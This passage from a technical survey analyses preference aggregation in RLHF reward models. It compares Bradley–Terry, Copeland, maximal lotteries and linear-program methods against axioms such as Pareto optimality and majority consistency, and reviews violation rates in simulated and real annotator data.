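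To apply this to the colours, suppose each annotator's three utilities are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. An annotator's favourite colour then has an average utility of 0.75, their second choice 0.5 and their last choice 0.25. Across annotators, R averages 0.6 and B averages 0.55, so on this estimate the Borda order picks the better colour.

But exchangeability holds only while the observer doesn't look at the options. If G is a paraphrase of R, its place between R and B isn't evidence of a large gap between them, because everyone ranks G next to R. There are then effectively only two answers, with expected utilities of about 0.67 for an annotator's favourite and 0.33 for the other. The average becomes 0.47 for R and 0.53 for B, so B, the majority's choice, is better. Maskin's argument is therefore strongest when the responses differ in substance, and it weakens when the sampler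 produces many versions of one answer.

Maskin replaces IIA with a modified condition, MIIA, which also lets the order of x and y depend on how many options each voter ranks between them. He proves that, with a continuum of voters, the Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies MIIA and several standard conditions, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by replacing continuity with a new condition, and *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a finite version for four or more candidates. For three candidates, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that satisfy MIIA and other reasonable conditions but are far from the Borda count.

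Maskin thus weakens independence to keep a consistent collective ranking, whereas Brandl and Brandt, in their theorem about maximal lotteries, give up the consistent ranking and keep independence. Neither theorem can show which condition a designer should give up.

Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues that counts against the claim that the Borda order is the better guide to average utility. The result assumes that annotators' utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each annotator chooses between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on their own utilities, multiplied by a constant η. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the chosen policy. For large η, the distortion of an unpenalised Bradley–Terry policy is at least about η, while that of the maximal lottery is at most about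 η/2, the lowest possible for any rule that uses the same information. These are worst cases over all populations and ways of sampling pairs, so they don't contradict Maskin's argument about expected utilities. But they show that using the Borda order to protect intense preferences can produce average utility far below the best achievable.

### One annotator per comparison

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) attribute RLHF's success, despite the many conditions it violates, to data sets usually containing only one label per pair. They assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators may label different pairs, and even a single annotator's labels may form a cycle. Under these assumptions, they prove that a Bradley–Terry fit with separate rewards satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency.

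The theorem holds because a Condorcet winner has the highest win total. With one label per pair, every recorded win share is 0 or 1, so a response's win total equals the number of rivals it beats, and a Condorcet winner beats all of them. Because it never loses, the best-fitting rewards are infinite in every case the theorem covers, but both ways of handling infinite rewards described earlier preserve the result.

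However, the "majority" for each pair in this theorem is a single person. If we draw a new annotator at random for each pair of colours, B beats both rivals with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. R beats both with probability 0.4, because everyone prefers R to G. With the remaining probability of 0.24, the labels form a cycle and all three rewards are equal. The fit is always consistent with the labels, but it is more likely to put R first than B, even though the actual majority prefers B.

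If one annotator labels all three pairs, B comes first 60% of the time, because the fit reproduces that person's ranking. This may be closer to practice, since Xiao and colleagues cite a procedure in which labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

Reward models also share parameters across prompts. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of prompts that all ask for a favourite colour, with one label per pair for each prompt, and it treats the prompts as identical. The labels then add up to the population's win shares, and the fit again ranks R first. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a trained reward model to follow the majority of the population, and it only weakly explains the success of RLHF.

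Xiao and colleagues also state that Pareto optimality fails under their assumption. They define Pareto optimality on the recorded labels, so a pair with a single label counts as unanimous. When the labels form a cycle, no ranking can agree with all of them. The failure comes from this definition and is not evidence that Bradley–Terry overrides real agreement.

For data sets with several labels per pair, they propose replacing each pair's labels with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting the rewards. If each response has its own reward, the resulting ranking follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. In the colours example, B beats two rivals, R beats one and G beats none. Given complete rankings, this method satisfies PMC, majority and Condorcet consistency, and Pareto optimality. The last holds because, if everyone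 prefers one response to another, the first beats the second and every rival that the second beats.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already take a majority vote among annotators before fitting the model. This requires enough labels to identify the majority. If the population is split 60–40, the majority of three randomly chosen annotators matches the population's majority only 65% of the time. Majority voting also treats a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous vote.

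### Large minorities

The maximal lottery always returns B, even though two fifths of the annotators rank it last. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to outcomes of this kind, but their criticism also applies to Bradley–Terry. With two responses, both the maximal lottery and an unpenalised Bradley–Terry policy always choose the one the majority prefers. When the majority is narrow, a few annotators changing their minds can switch either method completely to the other response.

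Kim and colleagues propose population-proportional alignment instead. If a share w of annotators rank a response first, the policy must return it with probability at least αw, where α is positive and may depend on the profile. With α = 1, the policy for the colours would return R 40% of the time and B 60%. They prove that maximal lotteries and Bradley–Terry without a KL penalty both violate this condition, however small α is.

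The condition also conflicts with majority consistency, because a majority-consistent policy always returns B, while a proportional one must sometimes return R. Kim and colleagues handle the conflict with an adjustable parameter that moves their policy between proportional shares and the Condorcet winner.

Random dictatorship, which returns a randomly chosen annotator's favourite, is exactly proportional, but pairwise comparisons do not contain enough information to implement it. For example, if half the annotators rank a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, every pair splits evenly and b is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank b, a, c and the other half c, a, b, every pair still splits evenly, but b is the favourite of half the annotators. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which first-choice shares are compatible with the comparisons and build a policy that satisfies a weaker form of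 proportionality.

Proportionality depends only on first choices, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so it guarantees no share of the outputs to a response that everyone ranks second. And when one answer is correct and the other false, giving the false one a share because some annotators prefer it would make the model worse.

### How much weight each condition carries

The table compares four rules, assuming complete rankings without ties, separate rewards and no KL penalty. The third column records whether the result stays the same when we remove a response that the rule would never return.

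| Rule | Respects unanimity | Always returns a Condorcet winner | Ignores responses it never returns | Gives every first choice some probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | yes | no | no | no |
| Bradley–Terry on majority labels | yes | yes | no | no |
| Maximal lottery | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Random dictatorship | yes | no | yes | yes |

Only unanimity holds for all four. Ge and colleagues observe that only some standard voting methods satisfy PMC. Maskin, who rejects IIA, considers the Pareto condition so undemanding that virtually every rule in use satisfies it.

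There is good reason for this agreement, because returning G instead of R gives all five annotators something they like less. Returning R instead of B disappoints three annotators and pleases two, but either choice would disappoint someone. An objection to R therefore needs a further premise, such as that each person's preference should count equally whatever its strength, or that the result should not depend on what else the sampler produced. Unanimity needs no premise about how to weigh one annotator against another, although it cannot correct a mistake that all annotators share.

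Concern for minorities is not a decisive reason to prefer Bradley–Terry either. When its ranking matches a minority's preference, as in the colour example, this is because of where annotators placed a third response. Under Bradley–Terry, a minority's size alone does not entitle it to a share of the outputs.

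## Methods that restore unanimity in reward learning

A shared reward model often cannot fit every comparison, and minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss sometimes produces a model that contradicts a unanimous preference. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the labels, the fitting procedure, the form of the reward or the choice of comparisons. Another option is to compute a maximal lottery from a preference model instead of learning a reward.

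### Fitting only the majority's choices

Xiao and colleagues propose simply fitting the reward to one majority label for each pair. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted this way satisfies pairwise majority consistency (PMC). If a linear reward can express the majority ranking, scaling up its weights brings the logistic loss arbitrarily close to zero. Any other ranking gets at least one majority label wrong, which adds at least log 2 to the loss. The proof works for any nondecreasing loss, convex or not, that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere.

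With separate rewards, this method gives the Copeland ranking, which also satisfies Pareto optimality (PO), but PO can fail with linear rewards. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule that returns a linear ranking and uses only the direction of each majority violates PO on some profile, even when every annotator's ranking is linear.

This is surprising because the Copeland rule also uses only majority directions, yet it respects unanimity. But linear rewards may be unable to produce the Copeland ranking. A rule limited to linear rewards must then overrule some majority, and if it treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote, it may overrule the unanimous one.

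The published proof uses nine responses with four features, but five responses with three features are enough. Let the feature vectors of a, b, c and d be the corners of a tetrahedron and that of e its centre. The feature vector of e is the average of the other four, so every linear reward gives e the average of their rewards, and e can never be the unique top response. Each row of the table gives a possible profile of five annotators.

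| Response that nobody ranks above e | Rankings, best first |
|---|---|
| a | b e a c d; c e a b d; c e b d a; two of d e a b c |
| b | two of a e b c d; two of c e b d a; one of d e a b c |
| c | two of a e b c d; two of b e c d a; one of d e a b c |
| d | two of a e b c d; two of b e d a c; one of c e d a b |

Linear rewards can produce all these rankings, since each ranking places one corner above e and three below it. The majorities are the same in all four profiles: e beats everything, a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. A rule that uses only majorities must therefore return the same reward for all four profiles. That reward scores at least one corner as high as e or higher, and in that corner's row all five annotators prefer e to that corner.

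A linear Bradley–Terry reward fitted to these majority labels puts a and b about 0.42 above e, so it violates PO on the first two profiles. Fitted to the original labels of the first profile, it puts a about 0.12 below e, which is the correct order, so relabelling can create a violation.

### Filling the ranking from the top

To satisfy both conditions, Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to PO, which fills the ranking one position at a time. For each position, it tries the remaining responses in descending order of majority wins. It accepts the first one that some linear reward function can place there without changing the positions already filled or violating a unanimous preference.

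A linear program carries out each test. It looks for weights θ that satisfy

θ·x ≥ θ·y + 1 for every pair in which x has to rank above y.

The 1 is arbitrary, because any weights that put all these pairs in strict order can be scaled up until every gap is at least 1. The number of tests grows at most with the square of the number of responses.

In the first profile of the table, e has four majority wins, a and b have two each, and c and d have one each. If we break ties alphabetically, the rule proceeds as follows.

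1. For first place it tries e, which no linear reward can put there. It then tries a, which fails because everyone prefers e to a. It accepts b.
2. For second place it accepts e.
3. It then accepts a, c and d in that order.

The resulting ranking is b, e, a, c, d, with rewards of 6, 0, −1, −2 and −3 respectively. It respects the unanimous preference for e over a. Without the PO requirement, the rule would have put a first.

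The rule satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and winner monotonicity. Winner monotonicity means that the top response stays on top if an annotator moves it up in their ranking. PMC holds because a majority ranking is also the Copeland ranking and respects unanimity, so every position passes the test if a linear reward can express that ranking. Majority consistency holds because an annotator who ranks the majority's favourite first has a linear ranking that passes the test for first place.

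These guarantees assume that every annotator's ranking is linear. Each ranking then satisfies all the unanimity constraints, so the rule always has an acceptable response to choose. Ge and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't need complete rankings, only the majority directions and the unanimous pairs, which one could estimate from a sample. Unanimity is hard to estimate, though. If different people label different pairs, the pairs that look unanimous may contradict one another, and then no reward can satisfy them all.

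The rule also violates separability. Ge and colleagues construct two groups of annotators for which the rule returns the same ranking, with a first and b second, but it ranks b above a when the groups are combined. Many weights can produce the same ranking of the responses in the data, and the rule's guarantees don't determine which weights to use, so two valid solutions can rank new responses differently.

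### Adding a correction to each response

When annotators' rankings are not linear, even a single annotator can be impossible to satisfy. In the earlier example from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, responses a, b and c have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2 respectively, so no linear reward can put b first. If everyone ranks them b, c, a, leximax Copeland subject to PO cannot fill even the first position.

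The paper's solution is to add a correction, called slack, to each response's reward:

r(x) = θ·x + s(x).

With θ = 1, a slack of 1.001 for b and none for the others, the rewards of a, b and c are 0, 2.001 and 2, which is the right order. Slack alone could produce any ranking, so the method looks for the smallest total amount that is enough. It solves one linear program, which minimises Σ |s(x)| subject to two kinds of constraint:

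- r(x) ≥ r(y) + γ for every unanimous pair and every majority pair that remains after the removal of cycles, where x is the preferred response and γ is a fixed minimum gap
- every weight in θ lies between −1 and 1

If the majority preferences form a cycle, no reward can agree with all of them, so the method first drops some. It sorts the responses by number of majority defeats, fewest first, and drops each majority preference that contradicts this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because the dominated response loses to the dominating one and to everything that beats the dominating one, so it has more defeats. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it keeps all its victories.

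The corrected reward satisfies PO, PMC, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency for any features, even if annotators' rankings are not linear. The proof that unanimous pairs survive relies on annotators whose rankings cover all the responses, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it claims that no assumptions are needed about how the comparisons were collected. With scattered labels, apparently unanimous pairs can form a cycle, and the linear program then has no solution.

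For m responses, the total slack is at most γ⌊m²/4⌋. The proof sets θ to zero and uses slack alone to space the rewards γ apart. In the worst case, the program needs at least half this bound. The paper shows this with a profile in which everyone agrees but the features lie so close together that no permitted θ can separate the rewards by more than γ/2.

A small total slack is not evidence that a linear reward nearly fits, because making γ smaller only changes the units. According to the paper, the total slack stays below a constant if γ is at most about 1/m². In the example with three responses, the smallest possible total is 1.5γ. With γ = 0.001, the program would set θ to 0.0005 and produce the same ranking as the paper's illustration with a total slack of 0.0015 instead of 1.001. Zero slack shows that a linear reward satisfies every constraint, but positive slack may only mean that γ is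 too large for the permitted weights.

The main drawback is that slack doesn't generalise. Each response in the data has its own slack value, unrelated to its features, so a new response has none. Only the linear part θ·x can score new responses, and the guarantees don't apply to the linear part. In the example with three responses, it ranks c above b, although everyone prefers b to c.

A second program in *Axiom Satisfiability* is meant to improve the linear part. For each constrained pair, it adds a penalty of λ times the amount by which the linear part's gap falls short of γ. Raising λ increases the slack, but the total never exceeds (γ + Δ√d) times m²/4, rounded down, where d is the number of features and Δ is the largest distance between two responses in a constrained pair.

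The first profile in the table shows why this may not be enough. After dropping the majority for d over a, both programs target the ranking e, a, b, c, d. If γ is small, they give e a slack of 2.5γ and return a linear part that ranks the responses a, b, e, c, d for any λ. This violates the unanimous preference for e over a, even though leximax Copeland subject to PO returns a linear reward that respects it.

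The failure follows from the impossibility theorem because the linear part depends only on majority directions. Every unanimous pair is also a majority pair, and the removal of cycles uses only numbers of defeats. Counting reversed pairs exactly doesn't help either. In this profile, the linear ranking with the fewest reversals among the remaining pairs is a, e, b, c, d, and the only pair it reverses is the unanimous one. It would be safer to require the linear part to rank the unanimous pairs correctly whenever it can, and to apply the penalty only to the other majorities. In the paper's experiments, the linear part still reverses fewer pairs than a linear Bradley–Terry reward.

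### Choosing the comparisons

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* keeps the ordinary loss and changes the data. A linear reward depends on a comparison only through the direction and length of the difference between the two responses' features, and, as in the earlier examples, frequent directions and long differences can outweigh a unanimous preference. The paper proves that a linear reward satisfies PO under the following conditions:

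- Each annotator's preferences are linear in the same features as the reward, and the labels contain no errors.
- The differences cover all directions uniformly and have the same length, and every annotator labels all of them.
- At least two annotators have different directions.
- The loss is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero.

The logistic loss meets the last condition. The result is stronger than the usual form of PO because it covers every possible pair of responses, including pairs that nobody compared.

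For Bradley–Terry, a short calculation shows why it holds. If t is the winner's reward minus the loser's, the loss from one label is

log(1 + exp(−t)) = log(2 cosh(t/2)) − t/2.

The first term on the right stays the same if the winner and loser swap places. Added up over all directions, it depends only on the length of θ. The labels matter only through the second term. The differences that annotator i prefers fill the half of the space on the side of that annotator's direction vᵢ, so by symmetry their sum points along vᵢ. If each vᵢ has length 1, the total loss for n annotators is

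n · G(|θ|) − k · θ·(v₁ + … + vₙ),

where G is a function of the length of θ alone and k is a positive constant. For any given length, the loss is lowest when θ points in the same direction as the sum of the annotators' directions. The sum ranks every unanimous pair correctly, because each annotator's direction does.

The paper's proof for general losses also relies on symmetry. If θ keeps its length and turns towards an annotator's direction, that annotator's loss falls. Suppose θ gives a negative reward gap to a difference x that every annotator prefers. Reflecting θ in the plane perpendicular to x brings it closer to every annotator's direction and lowers everyone's loss, so the original θ was not the best fit.

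PMC can still fail. Suppose two thirds of the annotators follow the direction (1, 0) and one third follow (0, 1). To agree with the majority on every pair, θ would have to point exactly along (1, 0), but the Bradley–Terry fit points along (2, 1). If two responses differ by (1, −3), the majority prefers the first, but the fitted reward is higher for the second. *Enforcing Axioms* questions whether PMC is desirable here, because the direction it requires would jump from one group's to the other's as soon as the larger group fell below half, while the fitted direction changes gradually.

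Even when directions are uniform, Bradley–Terry can violate PO if differences are longer in some directions than in others. The paper proves that this can happen with only two features and two groups of annotators. Lengths may vary if they follow the same bounded distribution for every direction and annotator. Engineers can make the lengths equal without new labels by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Correcting uneven directions may require reweighting the data or collecting more comparisons.

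Even a crude version of this helps in the earlier example with 201 prompts. Scaling all the differences to length 1 and giving the three types of prompt equal weight raises the unanimous favourite's chance of winning from 41% to 88%. The fitted θ is then about (0, 2.18), which is a positively weighted sum of the two groups' directions and so respects unanimity on every pair. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since three directions are far from uniform.

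Applying the theorem to a real reward model is much harder. A language model's last layer has thousands of features, so no data set can come close to covering every direction, and the paper doesn't estimate how many comparisons would be enough. Equal lengths also give a pair of near-copies as much influence as a pair of very different responses, although annotators are probably least reliable on near-copies. The directions also change if training changes the features.

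When the data record who made each label, one can reach the same result more directly by fitting a linear reward to each annotator separately and adding the rewards. If each fit recovers the direction of the annotator's true reward, the sum respects unanimity on every pair, however unevenly the comparisons were chosen. This method needs many labels per annotator, so it suits a handful of written principles better than a large crowd whose members each label a few pairs. The rewards also need a common scale, or annotators with larger rewards will count for more.

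### Replacing the reward with a preference model

A preference model can represent majority cycles, which no reward function can reproduce. If the model's estimates match the true win shares of a single population, a maximal lottery computed from them never returns a dominated response. This guarantee does not require annotators to have linear reward functions or the compared pairs to be specially chosen.

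The estimates don't have to be exact for this. Suppose every annotator prefers a to d. It is enough that the model

- predicts that a beats d more than half the time,
- predicts that a does at least as well as d against every other response in the game, and
- gives consistent answers, so that its probabilities for x over y and for y over x add up to 1.

If a maximal lottery could return d, these conditions would make the lottery's expected margin over d strictly larger than its expected margin over a, which is impossible by the earlier argument about nearly unanimous pairs. The third condition can fail if the model is biased towards whichever response comes first, but averaging its predictions over both orders fixes this.

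Small errors in the estimated win shares cause limited harm. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the combined probability of a and d in a lottery that returns d is at most 4ε/(1 + 2ε). For errors of up to five percentage points, this bound is about 18%, regardless of the number of responses. A Bradley–Terry fit with separate rewards is more sensitive to such errors because they add up over all of a response's comparisons. With the same estimates, it could rank d above a when there are 12 or more responses.

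But ordinary training doesn't ensure that the errors are small, since preference models share parameters too. Ge and colleagues, *Axiom Satisfiability* and *Enforcing Axioms* prove their positive results for rewards, not for preference models with shared parameters. No such theorem could cover all of these models, because they include the linear Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the wrong winner for the unanimous pair in the example with 201 prompts.

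A guarantee would therefore have to restrict the model or the data. The uniform-data theorem carries over to preference models of the form σ(θ·(x − y)). With uniform data, the model's predictions meet the three conditions above for every unanimous pair, so the maximal lottery returns no dominated response. But such a model cannot represent cycles, and its maximal lottery returns the response with the highest θ·x, so using the lottery has no advantage over using a linear reward.

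## Violation rates in simulated and real preference data

The impossibility proofs show that a linear Bradley–Terry reward can reverse a unanimous preference, but not how often it does. Two simulations and one collection of human rankings provide some measurements. The practical importance of these reversals also depends on how often annotators are unanimous.

### The six-response example with noisy labels

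In the six-response example from the proof by Ge and colleagues, the only unanimous preference is for c′ over its near-copy c. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulates this example with 60% of annotators following the direction (1, 1) and 40% following (−1, 0). Their labels are noisy, and an annotator whose utilities for two responses differ by t picks the higher-utility one with probability σ(50t).

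Rawat drew between 5 and 2,000 labels for each pair and ran each setting 30 times. The experiment compared a linear Bradley–Terry fit with leximax Copeland subject to PO, a rule that fills the ranking from the top without contradicting a unanimous preference. With 2,000 labels per pair, the Bradley–Terry reward reversed the unanimous pair and departed from the majority ranking in all 30 runs. Leximax Copeland never reversed the unanimous pair at any sample size, and by 100 labels per pair it returned the majority ranking in every run.

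More data made Bradley–Terry more likely to reverse the correct order. A rough normal approximation puts the chance of a reversal at about 56% with five labels per pair, 76% with 100 and over 99% with 2,000. With few labels, sampling noise often produces the correct order by luck, and adding labels removes that noise but not the bias that causes the reversal.

The simulation must have given leximax Copeland the information that everyone prefers c′ to c, because this could not be inferred from the labels alone. The two responses are so similar that, at this noise level, an annotator who prefers c′ picks it only 62% of the time. Someone working with real labels would not have this information.

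With 2,000 labels per pair, both methods ranked response a first in every run, so a policy that always returned the top response would behave identically under either method. Response a gives the smaller group of annotators its worst outcome, a utility of −2. Rawat concludes that the simulation confirms the difference in axioms but does not show a gain for the top-ranked response. The example was designed to make Bradley–Terry fail, so its 100% violation rate cannot be used to estimate how often failures occur elsewhere.

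### Random responses and growing disagreement

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* reports a simulation with randomly generated responses rather than ones placed by design. Each run has 50 responses with 25 random features, and a random linear reward determines a reference ranking. Eleven annotators then draw rankings from a Mallows model, which scatters them around the reference. At a dispersion of 0, every annotator has the reference ranking, and at 1 the rankings are completely random. The dispersion varies in steps of 0.1, with 20 runs at each step.

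It compared linear Bradley–Terry with the linear parts of the two linear programs from the previous section, without the corrections to individual responses. Bradley–Terry reversed substantially more pairs than either program, and the difference grew as annotators disagreed more. The program that penalises errors in its linear part had the lowest violation rates throughout, for both unanimous and other majority pairs.

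At high dispersion, the rates for unanimous pairs are based on very little data. Eleven random rankings agree about a given pair with probability 2/2¹¹, or 1 in 1,024. Fifty responses form 1,225 pairs, so a run at dispersion 1 has about 1.2 unanimous pairs on average, or about 24 across all 20 runs. These pairs are also unanimous only by chance, because the annotators' rankings are random.

At low dispersion, some of the reversals may come from the paper's restriction of every weight in the Bradley–Terry fit to between −1 and 1. Bradley–Terry needs large weights to fit strong agreement, and an earlier example with a single annotator showed that limiting the weights can itself reverse a unanimous preference. The limit matters less when annotators disagree a lot, because the best weights are then small. The linear programs have the same limit, but it hardly affects them because they only need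 reward gaps of 0.00001.

The paper also tried six responses with five features, where a linear reward can express every ranking. Neither linear program reversed any pair. The result for separate rewards implies that a Bradley–Terry fit without the weight limit would also have respected every unanimous pair. The violations in the larger simulation therefore depend on having more responses than a linear reward on the features can rank in every possible order.

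### Five people ranking four statements

The real rankings come from tests of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements to help people with different views find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four machine-written statements on a topic. For each trial, *Axiom Satisfiability* sampled 500 elections, which contain 2,000 statements, and fitted one linear reward to all of them. It compared only statements from the same election. The features were the 768 outputs of a frozen sentence-embedding model. In further trials, the paper compressed them to fewer features.

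The table gives the share of pairs that each method ranked in the wrong order. "LP" is the linear program that penalises errors in its linear part.

| Elections | Features | Unanimous pairs, BT | Unanimous pairs, LP | Other majority pairs, BT | Other majority pairs, LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 768 | 2.24% | 0.44% | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| 500 | 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% | 26.35% | 16.12% |
| 500 | 250 | 6.29% | 8.04% | 29.69% | 24.73% |
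| 500 | 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% | 31.40% | 28.17% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.70% | 5.91% | 29.03% | 17.26% |
| 100 | 25 | 14.93% | 13.69% | 36.53% | 32.52% |

With all 768 features, the linear program does far better on both kinds of pair. The paper's overall violation rates imply that about 760 of the 3,000 pairs in each trial were unanimous. Bradley–Terry therefore reversed about 17 unanimous preferences per trial, and the linear program reversed about three.

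With fewer features, however, Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the linear program in five of the eight compressed settings the paper tested, including all four with 500 elections. The linear program still did better on the other majority pairs in all eight.

The likely reason is that the two methods weigh votes differently. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a 5–0 vote has a strong effect, while a 3–2 vote has little because its two sides nearly cancel. The linear program gives both majorities equal weight. When the features cannot satisfy every majority, Bradley–Terry tends to reverse the narrow ones first. Many of its reversals may therefore be of 3–2 votes, where it is debatable whether the majority should always win. Reversals of unanimous pairs are harder to defend. Bradley–Terry does slightly worse than the linear program on these pairs in three of the compressed settings, all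 with 100 elections, and much worse only with the full set of features.

Several details of the setup favour the linear program in that case. The 500 elections have three independent reward gaps each, or 1,500 in total, and 768 weights are enough to get most of them in the right order. The linear program optimizes for that order, whereas Bradley–Terry fits the vote shares. The Bradley–Terry fit also kept the limit on its weights and ran for at most 100 iterations, which may have left it short of the best solution.

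Even the linear program's roughly three errors per trial were probably avoidable. There are about 760 unanimous pairs and 768 weights, so some linear reward ranks every unanimous pair correctly unless the features are nearly redundant. The stricter program suggested in the previous section should find such a reward.

These rates measure fit to the training pairs. With so many weights, a method can get an election right without learning anything that applies to others, and only a test on new elections could show whether it has learned more. The embedding is much smaller than a modern language model, and its features stayed fixed, whereas engineers usually adjust a reward model's features during training. Nobody trained a language model on the resulting rewards, so the experiment does not show whether 17 reversed pairs would noticeably change what a model writes.

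### How often everyone agrees

Suppose each annotator independently prefers the same response with probability q. The chance that n annotators all agree is

qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each annotator independently prefers the same option with probability q = 0.9, five annotators all agree on 59% of pairs, but fifty all agree on only 0.5%. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* also notes in a footnote that annotators are less likely to all agree on a comparison when there are more of them.

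This calculation treats all pairs as equally controversial. If everyone agrees about half the pairs and each annotator favours the more popular response with probability 0.8 on the rest, the average is still 0.9, but five annotators all agree on about 66% of pairs and fifty all agree on about 50%. For large groups, the frequency of unanimity depends almost entirely on how many pairs are uncontroversial, such as a useful answer next to a nonsensical one. A reward model probably ranks many of these pairs correctly as well.

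Most preference data sets cannot be used to measure how often Pareto violations occur, because they have only one label per pair and so every pair looks unanimous. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models RLHF data this way, with one randomly chosen annotator for each comparison.

A few data sets have several labels per pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports the average majority share, meaning the percentage of labels that agree with the majority, for four of them. This average limits how many pairs can be unanimous. A unanimous pair has a majority share of 100%, and any other pair has at least 50%, so if the average is p, at most a fraction 2p − 1 of the pairs can be unanimous.

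| Data set | Source of labels | Pairs | Labels per pair | Average majority share | Unanimous pairs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | people | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 26% |
| HelpSteer2 | people | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 48% |
| Reddit TL;DR | people | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | 68% |
| PersonalLLM | model-based scores | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 52% |

MultiPref allows a more direct estimate. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its comparisons. On 27.6% of comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts (Jha 2026, *Whose Gold?*). The crowdworkers and the experts gave the same label in 76.4% of those comparisons, so all four annotators agreed on about 21% of all comparisons, including some that they all called a tie.

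The two experts and the two crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the comparisons where each group was internally unanimous. These comparisons would have looked unanimous in a data set with only one group's labels. Agreement in a small sample can therefore hide disagreement in the population, so a reward model that contradicts a unanimous sample may not be contradicting a real consensus.

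Noisy labels can instead hide real agreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 74% of the time when they had originally called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The overall rate was 68%, though from only 75 comparisons.

If each person has a fixed preference and reports it correctly with probability s, they give the same answer twice with probability s² + (1 − s)². A repeat rate of 68% corresponds to s = 0.8. Five annotators with s = 0.8 who all prefer the same response would give identical labels about a third of the time. The study was about how language models use memory, and participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, so the noise may differ for other kinds of comparison.

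Agreement also varies with the data. *TaP* (2025), which introduces a method for generating preference data with language models, reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five independent annotators for each comparison, so researchers can count apparently unanimous pairs in a larger data set. Having several labels per pair helps separate clear cases from contested ones, but neither design shows whether a population would be unanimous.

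### Reward models on pairs where people agree

It would be useful to measure how often a current reward model misranks pairs on which all annotators agree. Standard benchmarks usually report accuracy against one label per pair, which combines these errors with the model's choices on pairs where annotators disagree.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) examines 50 tasks from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, drawn from those that its ten best reward models most often got wrong. Three doctoral students in language processing judged each task, and their majority vote matched the benchmark's answer 98% of the time. Trained reward models therefore fail on some comparisons that people can settle. But a majority of three may include a dissenter, and the tasks were chosen because the models did badly on them, so the result doesn't show how often reward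 models fail on unanimous pairs in general. The failures could also come from a lack of knowledge rather than from how training combines conflicting labels.

Ordinary accuracy figures can still provide an upper limit on how often a reward model reverses a unanimous preference. If a share p of annotators prefers the majority's choice in a pair, a model that agrees with the majority matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability p, and one that reverses the pair matches with probability 1 − p. Reversing the pair lowers expected accuracy on it by 2p − 1, which is 1 for a unanimous pair and close to 0 for a nearly even split. So the share of all pairs that are both unanimous and reversed cannot exceed the average majority share minus the model's accuracy.

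Annotators in HelpSteer2 agree with the majority 74% of the time on average. If a reward model matched 70% of their individual labels on the same pairs, it could reverse a unanimous preference on at most 4% of all pairs. This bound holds only if accuracy is measured against individual labels. A model that is 90% accurate against majority labels could in principle make all its errors on unanimous pairs, reversing up to 10% of the data.

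The size of the reward gap also matters, because it affects how strongly a policy trained with a KL penalty favours one response over another. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that ordinary reward models, which give each response a single number, predict similar rewards whether annotators strongly agree or diverge. A policy may therefore favour a unanimously preferred response only about as strongly as one that many annotators reject, even if the reward satisfies Pareto optimality.

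Overall scores are a poor guide to individual pairs. In Jha's study, labels from crowdworkers and experts produced the same ranking of six language models, even though the two groups disagreed on 23.6% of the comparisons where each group was unanimous. The differences largely cancelled out in the averages. A reward model with a good average score could likewise have systematic errors on a small set of unanimous pairs.

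### Written principles as annotators

Unanimity is more common when the "annotators" are a few written principles. Anthropic has asked people to judge responses by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and its Constitutional AI method has a language model compare responses using a written list of principles. *Enforcing Axioms* treats each principle as one voter and represents it as a direction in feature space. It bases this on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models encode some high-level concepts approximately as directions.

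If the differences between responses point in all directions equally often, two principles at an angle of φ degrees agree on a share 1 − φ/180 of pairs. Perpendicular principles agree half the time, and principles at 120 degrees agree a third of the time. Three mutually perpendicular principles all agree on a quarter of pairs, and ten all agree on about 0.2%. A long constitution of unrelated principles would therefore be unanimous as rarely as a large crowd, although principles that overlap in meaning would agree more often.

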